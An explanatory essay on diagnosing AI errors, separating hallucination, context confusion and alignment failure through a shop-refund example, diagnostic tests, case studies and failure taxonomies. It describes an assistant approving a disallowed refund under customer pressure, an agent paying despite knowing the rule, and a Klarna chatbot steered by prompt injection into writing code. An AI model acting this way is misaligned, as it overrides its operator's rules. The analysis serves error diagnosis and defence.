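Whether a model "could have" produced the right output depends on how hard a tester tries to get it. The tester can reword the prompt, allow more reasoning, take many samples or train the model further. If a model gives the right answer in 5% of attempts, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one right answer. If one right answer in 50 attempts is enough to show that the model could have answered correctly, nearly every failure would be a candidate for misalignment.

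A tester can also make the opposite mistake of stopping too early. If METR's model had failed a task under one prompt but could have solved it under another, a tester who tried only the first prompt would have wrongly recorded a capability failure.

The best reply is to state the test conditions and keep them close to those of the original failure. In the coat example, the tester removes only the customer's insistence. If the refusal rate rises from 60% to 99%, the assistant can apply the policy reliably, and the insistence accounts for the difference. Success after extra training is weaker evidence that the assistant already had the ability, because the training may have created it. A finding of capability failure also holds only for the conditions tested, and a later tester with a better prompt may overturn it.

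### Does every error become an alignment failure?

Developers generally want their models to give true answers, write working code and keep track of corrections. If any departure from what they want is an alignment failure, the term covers every hallucination, case of context confusion and bug. A definition that broad would be as hard to act on as the widest definitions of hallucination.

The Codex test distinguishes alignment failures from mistakes only if testers apply both of its conditions. A model that has never encountered Adam Kalai's birthday cannot produce the right date, so giving a wrong one is a capability failure. But it can say "I don't know", and if the user has asked it to answer only when it knows, a confident wrong date may also be an alignment failure.

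Calling an output an alignment failure is most useful when you also describe what the output missed and any evidence that the model could have done otherwise. For example, if a shop finds that its assistant approved 12% of late refunds when customers insisted and 1% when they did not, it knows to test the assistant against persistent customers and to put the 30-day limit in the refund software, where insistence has no effect.

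## How can the three be told apart when the output looks the same?

A developer at the shop finds a transcript in which the assistant told a customer that the refund period is 60 days. The correct period is 30 days. To fix the assistant, the developer has to find out what caused the error, and very different causes can produce the same reply.

### One reply, four possible causes

In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's AI assistant on 10 May when a rug will arrive. The application fetches a help page about delivery, and a long exchange about the rug follows. The customer then asks to return a lamp she bought on 26 March, 45 days earlier, and says she will close her account if the shop refuses. The assistant replies, "Our refund period is 60 days, so you can send the lamp back."

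The visible messages are the same in each of these four versions:

- **Missing policy.** A loading error left the refund policy out of the system prompt, so the model produced a number from patterns in its training text.
- **Overlooked policy.** The system prompt contains the 30-day limit, but it is one line in a very long context and had little effect on the reply.
- **Outdated policy.** The system prompt contains the 30-day limit, but the help page from the start of the conversation is last year's and mentions 60 days. The model used the old page.
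- **Pressure.** The system prompt contains the 30-day limit and nothing contradicts it. The assistant gave way because the customer threatened to leave.

If the application keeps a full log of the context, the developer should read it first to check whether the current policy was there and whether an old one was too. The log can't show whether the model overlooked the policy or gave in to the pressure, because the context is the same in both cases. Finding an old page in the log also doesn't prove that it affected the reply. To find that out, the developer has to change something and run the conversation again.

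### Five tests

Each test needs several runs because the system draws its tokens at random. *Interpretation errors are failures of the interpreter*, a short note by zby on programming with language models, separates this random variation from ambiguous requests, which allow several valid answers, and from interpretation errors, in which the model produces an output that the request rules out. Clearer instructions help with an ambiguous request but can make an interpretation error worse by overloading the context.

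The developer first runs the original conversation 20 times without changes, for comparison. Each test then makes one change and runs 20 times:

- **Fresh conversation.** Send only the customer's last message, including the threat, in a new chat with the same system prompt.
- **Policy beside the question.** Keep the whole conversation and insert the current policy just before the last message.
- **Reworded question.** Ask about the lamp in 20 different ways and keep everything else, including the threat.
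- **Pressure removed.** Delete the threat and nothing else.
- **Policy question only.** Keep the threat, but ask what refund period the current policy gives instead of asking for a decision about the lamp.

Replaying the customer's recorded messages is safer than having another model play the customer, because that model can introduce false details into the test. *Beyond IVR* (2026) describes a simulated shopper whose instructions included no payment method. When the assistant asked for one, the shopper answered "credit card".

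The table shows invented counts of how many replies out of 20 gave the correct limit of 30 days.

| Condition | Missing policy | Overlooked policy | Outdated policy | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fresh conversation | 5 | 19 | 19 | 3 |
| Policy beside the question | 19 | 18 | 13 | 4 |
| Reworded question | 7 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Pressure removed | 6 | 5 | 3 | 19 |
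| Policy question only | 6 | 11 | 4 | 20 |

Without the policy, the assistant is right about a third of the time, because 30 days is a common limit that it can guess. A rise from 4 to 19 is very unlikely to be chance. The rise from 4 to 10 in the overlooked-policy column is less convincing, because a gap at least that large would appear in about one comparison in ten even if rewording made no difference. Even after 20 right answers out of 20, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%.

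| Test | Outcome | Supported diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | Nearly all replies correct | Overlooked or outdated policy |
| Fresh conversation | Little change | Missing policy or pressure |
| Policy beside the question | Nearly all replies correct | Missing or overlooked policy |
| Policy beside the question | Partial improvement | Outdated policy competing with the current one |
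| Policy beside the question | Little change | Pressure |
| Reworded question | Some wordings work much better | Policy available but unreliably used |
| Pressure removed | Nearly all replies correct | Pressure |
| Policy question only | Correct limit stated, but refund still approved when asked | Pressure |
| Policy question only | Often the wrong limit | Missing, overlooked or outdated policy |

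No single test separates all four causes. The fresh-conversation and inserted-policy tests together nearly do, but they leave some doubt about whether the model overlooked the policy or used an outdated one. Deleting only the old help page would remove that doubt.

### What each test leaves open

A fresh conversation removes the old page, the assistant's earlier replies and most of the text at once, so a correct answer there doesn't show which of them caused the error. The answer could also be a lucky guess. The developer can check this by changing the limit in a test copy of the policy to an unusual number, such as 37 days. If the assistant then says 37, it almost certainly used the policy.

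Placing the policy beside the question can correct the answer either by supplying a missing rule or by drawing attention to one that was already there. A corrected answer therefore doesn't show whether the policy was missing, though the log can. If the error persists, pressure is only one possible explanation. The model might also be giving more weight to an old page that mentions lamps by name than to a general rule.

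Rewording is the weakest of the five tests. It resembles the re-elicitation test Kim and colleagues use to separate semantic illusions from confabulations, and it has the same problem with lucky guesses. Failure under every wording doesn't show the policy is absent, because all 20 versions share the same long conversation.

Deleting the threat also makes the message shorter and changes its tone. A better control replaces the threat with a neutral remark of about the same length. Even then, the developer can't be sure that the assistant gave way to the threat. If the customer had instead mentioned being loyal to the shop for ten years, the model might have misunderstood the shop's rules and treated that as grounds for an exception.

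If the assistant states the limit correctly but still approves the refund, that is useful evidence of alignment failure under the Codex test. It does not prove that the rule influenced the original reply, because the assistant may have drawn on the rule only when asked directly about the policy.

The causes can also combine. Suppose the assistant is right in 18 of 20 runs with the old page alone, in 17 with the threat alone, and in only 5 with both. Removing either one would fix most of the wrong replies. A developer who tried only the pressure test or only the fresh page would therefore have good evidence for blaming a single cause, the customer's threat in the first case and the help page in the second.

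### Why one reply can have several labels

Hallucination, context confusion and alignment failure describe different aspects of a reply, so they can overlap. Hallucination means that a claim does not match a reference, context confusion is a cause of error, and alignment failure means that the output differs from what somebody intended. Similarly, a parcel can be late, delayed by snow and in breach of the shop's delivery promise.

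| Cause | Hallucination | Context confusion | Alignment failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing policy | Yes, judged against the shop's policy | No, since the conversation never contained the policy | Possibly, if the assistant could have said it didn't know |
| Overlooked policy | Yes | Yes | No evidence of one |
| Outdated policy | Yes against the current policy, no against the old page | Yes | No evidence of one |
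| Pressure | Yes | No | Yes, if the assistant could have refused and could tell that the shop wanted it to |

All four replies are hallucinations when judged against the current policy, so the developer cannot tell from that label alone what to repair. Whether the label applies also depends on the wording. If the assistant had given in by writing "I'll make an exception for you", it would have broken the shop's limit without making a false claim about the refund period.

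Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, keep the label and the cause apart in a formal account. They compare the claims a reader would take from the model's output with the claims a well-informed person could draw from reliable material. The output is free of hallucination if

P_AI ⊆ P_human

that is, if every claim in the first set also belongs to the second. They list the places where something can go wrong separately, including the training data, an ambiguous prompt, random sampling and the reader's interpretation. Any of these can make the comparison fail.

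They set a stricter standard for ambiguous prompts, under which the model should make only claims that are true in every situation that could have produced the prompt. For example, a customer could ask "Can I still return it?" 20 or 45 days after purchase. If the return window is 30 days, "Yes" is correct only on day 20, while "You can return it within 30 days of purchase" is correct on both days.

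Some writers deliberately give the same error two labels. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that hallucinations "reveal both a limitation and a misalignment". Its example is a model that invents court cases in a legal briefing because it produces text that sounds like a lawyer's. Both labels can be right, since the model may be unable to supply a real case and the user would still have preferred a gap to an invented one. But calling the error a misalignment requires separate evidence that the model could have left the gap.

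### Wrong belief, wrong plan and ignored goal

The distinction matters more in practice when an agent can issue the refund as well as talk about it. Liu and colleagues divide agents' errors into three kinds. In a hallucination, the agent has a wrong belief about its environment. In a planning error, its beliefs are right but it takes the wrong action. In an instruction-following error, its beliefs are right but it ignores the goal. "Belief" here means the state of the world that the agent's text and actions imply.

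In their example, an agent is told to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click a Submit button. They call this a hallucination because the action implies that the button exists. The table applies the division to the lamp.

| Error | What the refund agent does |
|---|---|
| Wrong belief | Gives the limit as 60 days and issues the refund |
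| Wrong plan | Gives the limit as 30 days, but sends a courier for the lamp before checking when the customer bought it |
| Ignored goal | States that day 45 is too late under the shop's rules, then issues the refund |

Liu and colleagues also describe incentive errors, in which a model may be uncertain but gives a confident answer because training or the prompt encouraged one. The reply with the missing policy could be an incentive error if a test showed that the model was unsure of the number.

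Their scheme can classify the reply made under pressure in two conflicting ways. Under their formal definition, "Our refund period is 60 days" is a hallucination because it is false. But if the assistant can report the 30-day limit whenever someone asks, the division for agents suggests an ignored goal rather than a wrong belief. The classifications differ because the definition depends only on the words, while the division depends on what the model represents. A developer can avoid the difficulty by recording both that the claim was false and that the assistant could state the correct rule.

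A case in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a benchmark with simulated customers, shows the two kinds of error separately. A customer reports that a company removed a service from her plan by mistake and asks why. The company's system confirms the mistake, so the assistant should approve her request and close the case. Some models handed her over to a person instead, which was the wrong ending but involved no false claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash closed the case correctly but told her the error had happened "during an update", which no tool result supported. A grader that checked only the ending would pass Gemini's reply and fail the models that handed her over. Two other models answered her without a handover and without going beyond the tool result.

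It can also be unclear which belief to attribute to an agent. *CARE* (2026) describes a real conversation in which a customer told a support agent that they meant a different order. The agent's text acknowledged the correction, but the confirmation card below it still showed the old order. The customer confirmed the card, and the conversation was transferred to a human before anyone had checked the intended order. Reviewers confirmed the defect. This is context confusion in the card but not in the text, and someone would have to check the log to find out whether the model passed on the old order or the surrounding code kept it.

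In another conversation from the same system, a card also looked suspicious, but the reviewers judged it correct because it was only the order picker's first suggestion, which the design allowed the system to show before the customer confirmed anything. A reader of the two transcripts who didn't know the design could easily have reported both as errors.

### When an ignored instruction counts as hallucination

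Some researchers extend "hallucination" to errors about the request itself. In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) use "intent hallucination" for an answer that leaves out part of a request or responds to something not in it, even if every statement in the answer is true.

In one of their examples, a user asks for three European explorers, particularly from Spain, who sailed round the world. The model names Ferdinand Magellan, who was born in Portugal, so they count the condition about Spain as omitted. In another, a user asks for a summary of an article but forgets to include it, and the model summarises an invented article. They call this misinterpretation. The Magellan example is ambiguous. He sailed for Spain, which some readers would accept, and he died before his expedition completed the voyage, so the answer also has a factual problem.

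Formally, a request q contains a set of constraints C(q), such as "explorers", "from Spain" and "three". The model responds as if the set were Ĉ(q), and an intent hallucination occurs when the difference between the two sets changes the answer. Nobody can observe Ĉ(q) directly, so a judge has to infer it from the output. Hao and colleagues do this by having GPT-4o split the request into constraints, weight them by importance and decide whether the answer meets each one. The score is

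10 × (weight of the constraints met) / (weight of all constraints)

Suppose we give "explorers", "from Spain" and "sailed round the world" a weight of 3 each and "three" a weight of 2. An answer that misses only "from Spain" scores 10 × 8/11, or about 7.3. Hao and colleagues regard 9 or more as strong adherence and 7 to 8 as partial.

Their benchmark, FaithQA, has 20,068 requests. In 5,000 of them, the model has to write a list of facts, a story or a poem that meets several conditions. The other 15,068 require several texts, but one is missing, and the model should notice this and either ask for the text or decline. To limit costs, they tested seven models on samples of 150 questions from each category. The table gives the share of answers with a perfect score for three of the models.

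| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List facts that meet several conditions | 49% | 37% | 20% |
| Write a story | 38% | 34% | 8% |
| Write a poem | 40% | 60% | 7% |
| Evaluate a response with one input missing | 9% | 29% | 23% |
| Relate three articles with one missing | 12% | 15% | 22% |
| Summarise three articles with one missing | 6% | 9% | 11% |

The models are from 2023 and 2024 and include no reasoning models, so the percentages don't describe current systems. The contrast between the two halves of the table is more useful. The halves probably measure different abilities, because Mistral-7B was the weakest of the three at meeting conditions but detected missing articles slightly more often than the others.

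Two of the paper's conclusions go further than its results. Hao and colleagues report that performance consistently falls as requests gain conditions, but GPT-4o's share of perfect answers on technology questions rose from 42% to 53%. They also conclude that fact-checking is less effective for larger models. But by their own definition, GPT-4o's flawed answers were factually accurate less often than those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so a fact-checker should catch more of GPT-4o's.

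In a check on 1,000 answers, the constraint score was much closer to human scores than a model's single overall grade was, with a mean squared error of 0.50 against 4.72. But the human judges also scored each answer constraint by constraint, so the result shows that GPT-4o could apply the method much as people did, not that the method is the best way to judge an answer.

The larger problem with "intent hallucination" is that the term covers failures with different causes. Hao and colleagues attribute failures to write lines of an exact length to the way models split text into tokens, which would make them capability failures. A model that responds as if a missing article were present has misread its context. In other cases, the response included an acknowledgment that it didn't meet a condition, or labelled the article it discussed as hypothetical. Discussing an openly hypothetical article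 involves no false claim, so Liu and colleagues' definition would exclude it, even though the user didn't get what they asked for.

Simple tests could separate these. A tester could ask whether Magellan came from Spain, or supply the missing article and repeat the request. "Intent hallucination" is a reasonable name for the gap between a request and an answer, but someone has to run such tests to know which repair is needed.

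### The Air Canada chatbot

Public cases are usually reported without tests, and sometimes without basic information about the system. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

On 11 November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that said customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

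The tribunal found that Air Canada failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees. It rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page.

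Commentators soon called the error a hallucination, including Yao in *Air Canada Held Responsible for Chatbot’s Hallucinations*. But according to the decision, Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may have followed fixed rules and returned a scripted answer that was inaccurate or out of date. According to National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication, an Air Canada spokesperson said the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. The conversation also took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, though language models already existed.

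The claim was false according to Air Canada's own page, so it meets a very broad definition of hallucination. But the evidence suggests that the cause was an ordinary data error in a script, though it doesn't prove this. The spokesperson's remark was not evidence before the tribunal, and a company might just as readily promise to "update" a language model's instructions as a script. A copy of the script would settle the question. Asking Moffatt's question twenty times would also have helped, since a simple scripted system would have returned the same sentence every time.

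The tribunal could decide who was liable without knowing the cause. Anyone who had to repair the chatbot would have needed it.

### The Klarna assistant

The record is clearer for Klarna, a Swedish payments company that introduced a customer-service assistant in early 2024. Klarna built the assistant with OpenAI's models, and it soon handled two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, according to Fortune (2024). IBTimes UK's *This £5.5B Start-Up Laid Off 700 Employees 2 Years Ago* lists refunds, returns, payments and cancellations among the assistant's tasks.

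That month, the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer tested Klarna's chatbot for 15 minutes and could not get it to state anything false (*Klarna’s AI chatbot*, 2024). When the tester tried to discuss something other than shopping, the chatbot transferred the conversation to a human agent. But another user got it to write code by wording the request cleverly. The article calls this prompt injection, which means using text in a model's input to get round its instructions.

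People sometimes cite the case as a correct answer outside the assistant's role. The article doesn't report whether the code worked, but the assistant left its role either way. If the code did work, there is no false claim to justify calling the output a hallucination. Nobody has shown that the assistant lost or misread anything in the conversation, so there is no sign of context confusion either.

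The evidence partly supports the remaining explanation, alignment failure. Klarna apparently wanted the assistant to stay on its permitted topics, and the transfer to a human shows that the assistant could do so. It is less certain that the assistant could recognize the code request as out of bounds, because the user had worded it to get past the restrictions. A tester could check this by sending the same request in plain words and then asking the assistant whether its role included writing code. "Prompt injection" is the more useful name for choosing a repair, because it points to adding a check outside the model that blocks code in replies.

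An accurate answer can still count as an error if it falls outside the assistant's scope. One scoring scheme in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) deducts points whenever an account-recovery assistant directly answers a question on another subject, even if the answer is accurate. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests whether models keep to such limits in 21 roles, including a banking helper that may explain how to activate a card but may not give financial advice. Correct financial advice from that helper would pass a factuality test but fail this one.

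A later dispute about Klarna concerns intent in a broader sense. In May 2025 the company's chief executive acknowledged that it had focused too much on costs and that service quality had suffered. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes the assistant's answers as technically correct but formulaic, and blames an "intent deficit", in which the system optimised for low costs rather than customer relationships. This is an interpretation, and the paper warns against blaming a single cause. If it is right, the assistant may have done what Klarna set it up to do, and the mistake would lie in the company's objective. That would be closer to what Avižienis and colleagues call a specification fault than to the model failing to follow its developer's intent.

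## How are errors sorted in whole applications and agents, and how reliably?

The developer who investigated the lamp refund had one reply to explain and could rerun the conversation. A company that runs agents may have thousands of failed runs, each with dozens of steps, and needs a way to sort them in bulk. Researchers and companies have published several taxonomies for this. Some label a whole run, some label a single step, and others list the ways a system could fail, so the same error can appear under very different headings.

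### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It covers systems in which several LLM agents share a task, for example one that writes a program and another that tests it. The researchers read traces, which are logs of what the agents wrote and did during a run, and derived 14 failure modes from them. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises the three categories into which the modes fall:

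- **System design issues:** an agent violates the specification of its task or role, or has no condition that tells it when to stop.
- **Inter-agent misalignment:** coordination breaks down, for instance because a conversation restarts, the agents drift away from the task, or one agent ignores another's input.
- **Task verification:** the agents check an intermediate or final result badly or not at all.

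The categories give some guidance on repair. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches them to three places where a developer can add checks: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the finished work.

*Multi-agent systems fail like organizations*, a summary of the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, attributes 44.2% of failures to system design issues and 32.3% to inter-agent misalignment, which leaves about 23.5% for task verification. The full dataset has 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks, and a language model assigned the labels. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, which offers labels for 1,242 traces, identifies the model as OpenAI's o1.

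"Misalignment" in MAST means poor coordination between agents, not a departure from what people want. Suppose the shop has one agent for returns and another for payments. The returns agent reports that the customer bought the lamp 45 days ago, but the payments agent ignores the message and issues a refund. MAST classes this as inter-agent misalignment, even if the payments agent only overlooked one line in a long log. If a single agent recognises that day 45 is too late and pays anyway, it has disobeyed its task specification, which MAST classes as a system design issue. The 32.3% therefore does not estimate how often agents are misaligned in the usual sense. The name "system design issues" can also mislead, because the category includes agents that disobey clear instructions.

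The list of failure modes depends on the kind of system the researchers studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST came from systems whose agents share a workspace and a central coordinator. The paper's newer taxonomy covers agents that act for different people or organisations and keep their own private information. It has no counterpart for three MAST modes (loss of conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition) because they require a shared process. It also adds modes, such as "undiscovered capability".

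*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model for advice, warns that comparisons between systems can mislead because several coordination failures can occur only if agents communicate. A system with little communication will therefore have few of them. On software repairs, ignored advice became a substantial source of failure when something other than the agent decided when to consult the stronger model. A company that added an adviser and then saw more inter-agent misalignment might only have created more opportunities for it.

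### Labelling each step

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labels individual errors and records where each one occurred. Its dataset contains 148 traces with 841 errors, nearly six per trace. Some traces come from agents that search the web to answer questions, and others from an agent that fixes software. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging labelled the errors.

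The taxonomy's three areas are reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. System execution includes many errors long familiar to programmers, such as missing access keys, wrong file permissions, infinite loops and requests for pages that do not exist. The reasoning area includes badly formed JSON and hallucinations, which are either false statements in ordinary text or invented tool results and abilities.

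Even with such fine categories, some errors fit more than one. In one example, an agent was instructed not to print more than 500 characters, but it printed an entire output. The annotators called this a context handling failure, which covers failures to retain context or instructions. Another TRAIL category, "Instruction non-compliance", fits equally well. To choose between them, an annotator has to know whether the model lost track of the limit or disregarded it, and the trace alone may not show that. The developer had the same difficulty with the overlooked policy and the customer's threat.

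Deshpande and colleagues added length limits and forced the software agent in TRAIL to explore so that it would make more errors. The numbers in TRAIL therefore do not estimate how often agents make mistakes in ordinary use.

### Lists based on literature and expert analysis

Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, lists 15 modes and groups them by where they arise in an application:

- **Reasoning failures** arise inside the model even when the prompt is correct. They are hallucination, self-contradiction, plans that collapse or loop, overconfidence, and failure to follow the constraints of a task.
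- **Input and context failures** arise before the model generates anything. They are ambiguous prompts, prompt injection, lost or truncated context, unfamiliar subject matter and conflicting instructions.
- **System and operational failures** arise in the surrounding application. They are faulty tool calls, tools that break, communication breakdowns between agents, violations of business rules, and loss of quality through cost-cutting.

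Vinay draws the modes from published research, including MAST, whose terms appear in several of the definitions. The list is useful as a checklist before launching an application, but it does not show which failures are common. It can also miss important cases. Vinay describes loss of context as text pushed out of the model's context window. The corrected purchase date for the scarf was still in the window when the assistant used the old one, so that error has no obvious place on the list.

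According to Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), the company's AI Red Team used another method, called failure mode and effects analysis. In this engineering method, people list how each part of a system could fail and work out the consequences. The team, which attacks Microsoft's AI systems to find weaknesses, did the analysis with staff from across the company. The analysis covered future agents as well as existing ones, so it could include failures nobody had observed yet. The team separated failures unique to agents from those already known in other AI systems.

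In June 2026, Microsoft announced a revision of its taxonomy of agent failures, based on a year of red teaming, in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*. Feedbagel's *Microsoft AI Red Team updates agentic AI failure taxonomy* reports seven additions, including compromised software suppliers and goal hijacking. The original list already included agent impersonation and memory poisoning. Many of these modes describe attacks, which helps security teams plan defences but is of little use for classifying errors that involve no attacker, such as an agent forgetting a date.

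### Where three familiar errors go

The table shows where each taxonomy puts an invented fact, lost context and a departure from what somebody intended.

| Taxonomy | Invented fact | Lost context | Departure from intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | No mode of its own | Loss of conversation history (system design) or conversation reset (inter-agent misalignment) | Disobeying the task specification (system design) or task derailment (inter-agent misalignment) |
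| TRAIL | Hallucination (reasoning) | Context handling failure (planning and coordination) | Instruction non-compliance (reasoning) or goal deviation (planning and coordination) |
| Vinay | Hallucination (reasoning) | Loss of context and truncation (input and context) | Failure to follow task constraints (reasoning) or violation of business rules (system and operational) |
| Microsoft | Among the failures already known from other AI systems | Memory poisoning, if an attacker corrupted what the agent had stored | Goal hijacking, if an attacker redirected the agent |

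A company that used only MAST would not record hallucinations as a separate kind of error. If the coding agent invented a refund limit and the testing agent accepted it, the run would probably count as a verification failure. That label would help the company improve its testing, but the company couldn't tell from it how often the coding agent invented things.

None of the taxonomies has a single heading for departures from intent. Vinay uses "misalignment" in a third sense, for output that follows its instructions but breaks a business rule. If nobody told the assistant about the 30-day limit, approving a refund on day 45 would be misalignment in this sense. It would not be an alignment failure under the Codex paper's test, because the assistant could not have known that the shop wanted a refusal.

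Labelled runs can show which errors are frequent, but the results depend on the models that produced the runs. Rahmanian and colleagues found that the most frequent errors in DeepSeek-R1's class diagrams were mismatches between the model's reasoning and its code. In 20 traces from the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, departures from the written requirements were more common than these mismatches. *MAESTRO* (2026) also found that different models failed in their own characteristic ways in the same kinds of system. A developer who changes models should therefore measure the error frequencies again before deciding what to fix.

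### Twenty-two silent failures

Most of these traces come from benchmarks, where a run ends with a success or a failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) instead studied a deployed agent, a personal assistant that Wu operates. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its results to the user over WhatsApp and Discord. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which the agent failed while its automated checks reported that everything was fine. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

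Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment or platform quirk | 1 | A safety wrapper fails because the computer lacks a command that it needs |
| Mistaken design assumption | 4 | A program expects a fixed number of lines, but the model sometimes leaves one out |
| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | An exhausted quota reaches the operator only as "Bad Gateway" |
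| Chained hallucination and fabrication | 4 | An error message turns into a false industry report |
| Operational omission or diagnostic blind spot | 8 | A finished job never runs because nobody added it to the schedule |

Eighteen of the 22 incidents were not classed as fabrication, and most of those would be familiar to programmers. The swallowed errors resemble the case in which a careless exception handler reported a crash as "Refund refused".

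The false industry report shows how a classical fault can lead to a hallucination. A malformed character in collected text cut off a request to a model, and the server returned an error. The logging code wrote its diagnostic messages to the wrong output stream, so they ended up in a cache that should have held summaries of the user's notes. A model then had to find common themes in the cache. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. A three-character change to the code redirected the diagnostic messages and kept them out of the cache.

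Wu concludes that in all four fabrications the model behaved as trained and the fault lay in the "polluted context" that the system had given it. The four incidents do not support this equally well:

- In the false report, the context contained error messages where the model expected summaries.
- In another incident, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with invented instructions for changing a computer's security settings.
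- An evening digest announced a software release that had never happened. The context contained a true list of research papers, but nothing explained why the list was there.
- A weekly review contained leftover headings presented as real content. The call to the model had failed, and a fallback script produced the text.

No model wrote the review in the last incident, so that incident cannot show how a model responds to polluted context. The list of papers was also accurate, and the system's error was failing to label it. Two incidents clearly fit Wu's description, and the digest fits if "polluted" includes missing labels.

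Polluted context may not have been the whole cause either. A different model might have replied that its input contained only error messages. To find out, a tester would have to give the same cache to several models. If some reported the problem and others invented a crisis, both the choice of model and the logging code would matter.

A study of one system can show that this chain of events happens and detail each link, but it cannot show how common the chain is, and Wu does not claim that the frequencies apply elsewhere. A person reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, but this operator may have been unusually attentive. Unit tests discovered almost none, partly because the study covers only silent failures, and a failure that a test catches straight away never becomes silent. The study also leaves out failures that were still hidden when it ended.

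The classes also did not help much with prediction. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the earlier checks would not have fully caught any of them. In 13 cases, the checks added afterwards would stop at least half of the same problem from recurring. A taxonomy built from past failures may likewise serve as a record of what to look for again.

Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, operated the system, investigated its failures and chose the classes. No independent person sorted the same incidents, so nobody knows whether someone else would have put the false report under fabrication or swallowed errors.

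### Agreement beyond chance

The usual way to check a classification is to have two people label the same items separately and compare the results. The percentage of items on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who both use the same label for almost every item will often agree by chance.

Suppose two annotators each read 200 replies from the shop's assistant and decide which ones contain a hallucination. Each marks 160, or 80%.

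| | Annotator B: hallucination | Annotator B: no hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator A: hallucination** | 145 | 15 |
| **Annotator A: no hallucination** | 15 | 25 |

They agree on 170 replies, or 85%. But if each had marked a random 80% of the replies as hallucinations, both would have marked a given reply 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and neither would have marked it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They would therefore have agreed on 68% of the replies by chance.

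Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here

κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.53, despite 85% agreement, because of the 55 replies that at least one annotator judged free of hallucination, both judged only 25 to be so.

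The same percentage agreement can give a higher kappa if the labels are more evenly balanced. If each annotator had marked half the replies, 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. In HalluHard, the test of cited claims in longer replies, two human checkers agreed 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. Kappa would be 0.85 if each had found half the claims unsupported, but about 0.58 if each had found 90% unsupported.

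Kappa measures how consistently annotators label errors, so it can be high even when their labels are incorrect. For example, two annotators who both wrongly believe that the shop's limit is 60 days will agree perfectly about which replies are wrong.

### How well do people agree about agents' failures?

When Cemri and colleagues first compared their labels for MAST, kappa was only 0.24, which shows that names such as "task derailment" are not self-explanatory. Kappa rose to 0.88 after further work on the definitions, so people can learn to apply them consistently, but a new team with only the written list would probably agree less. Cemri and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.79 on systems they had not used to develop the taxonomy.

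A more recent study, *Repair or Resample?* (2026), found lower agreement with a simpler scheme that reduced MAST to four categories. Three people with software backgrounds practised on examples, then labelled failures independently. Their agreement on the main category was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. They agreed more on the type of step at which someone could intervene, with a kappa of 0.81. All three chose the same step in about 74% of cases, and at least two did in about 96%.

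These results suggest that people can often agree on where a run went wrong even when they don't agree on what to call the problem. The location may be more useful to a developer than the label. When the study's three annotators disagreed, a fourth reviewed all the evidence and could overrule them.

### Can another model do the sorting?

Human labelling takes too long for thousands of traces, so most large studies use a language model as the annotator. *Ask Your Advisor* reports that in the original MAST validation, the model annotator had 94% accuracy against expert labels and a kappa of 0.77.

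The model decided separately whether each of the 14 modes was present in a trace, and most modes are absent from most traces. If accuracy here means simple agreement, and the model and the experts marked modes as present equally often, the accuracy of 94% and kappa of 0.77 imply that about 15% of the labels were "present". A program that always answered "absent" would then have been about 85% accurate, with a kappa of zero. The model did far better than that, but its kappa describes its performance more fairly than its accuracy does.

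*Ask Your Advisor* reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main MAST label in its own failed runs. Without the distribution of labels, readers can't convert that percentage into a kappa or compare it directly with the earlier kappa.

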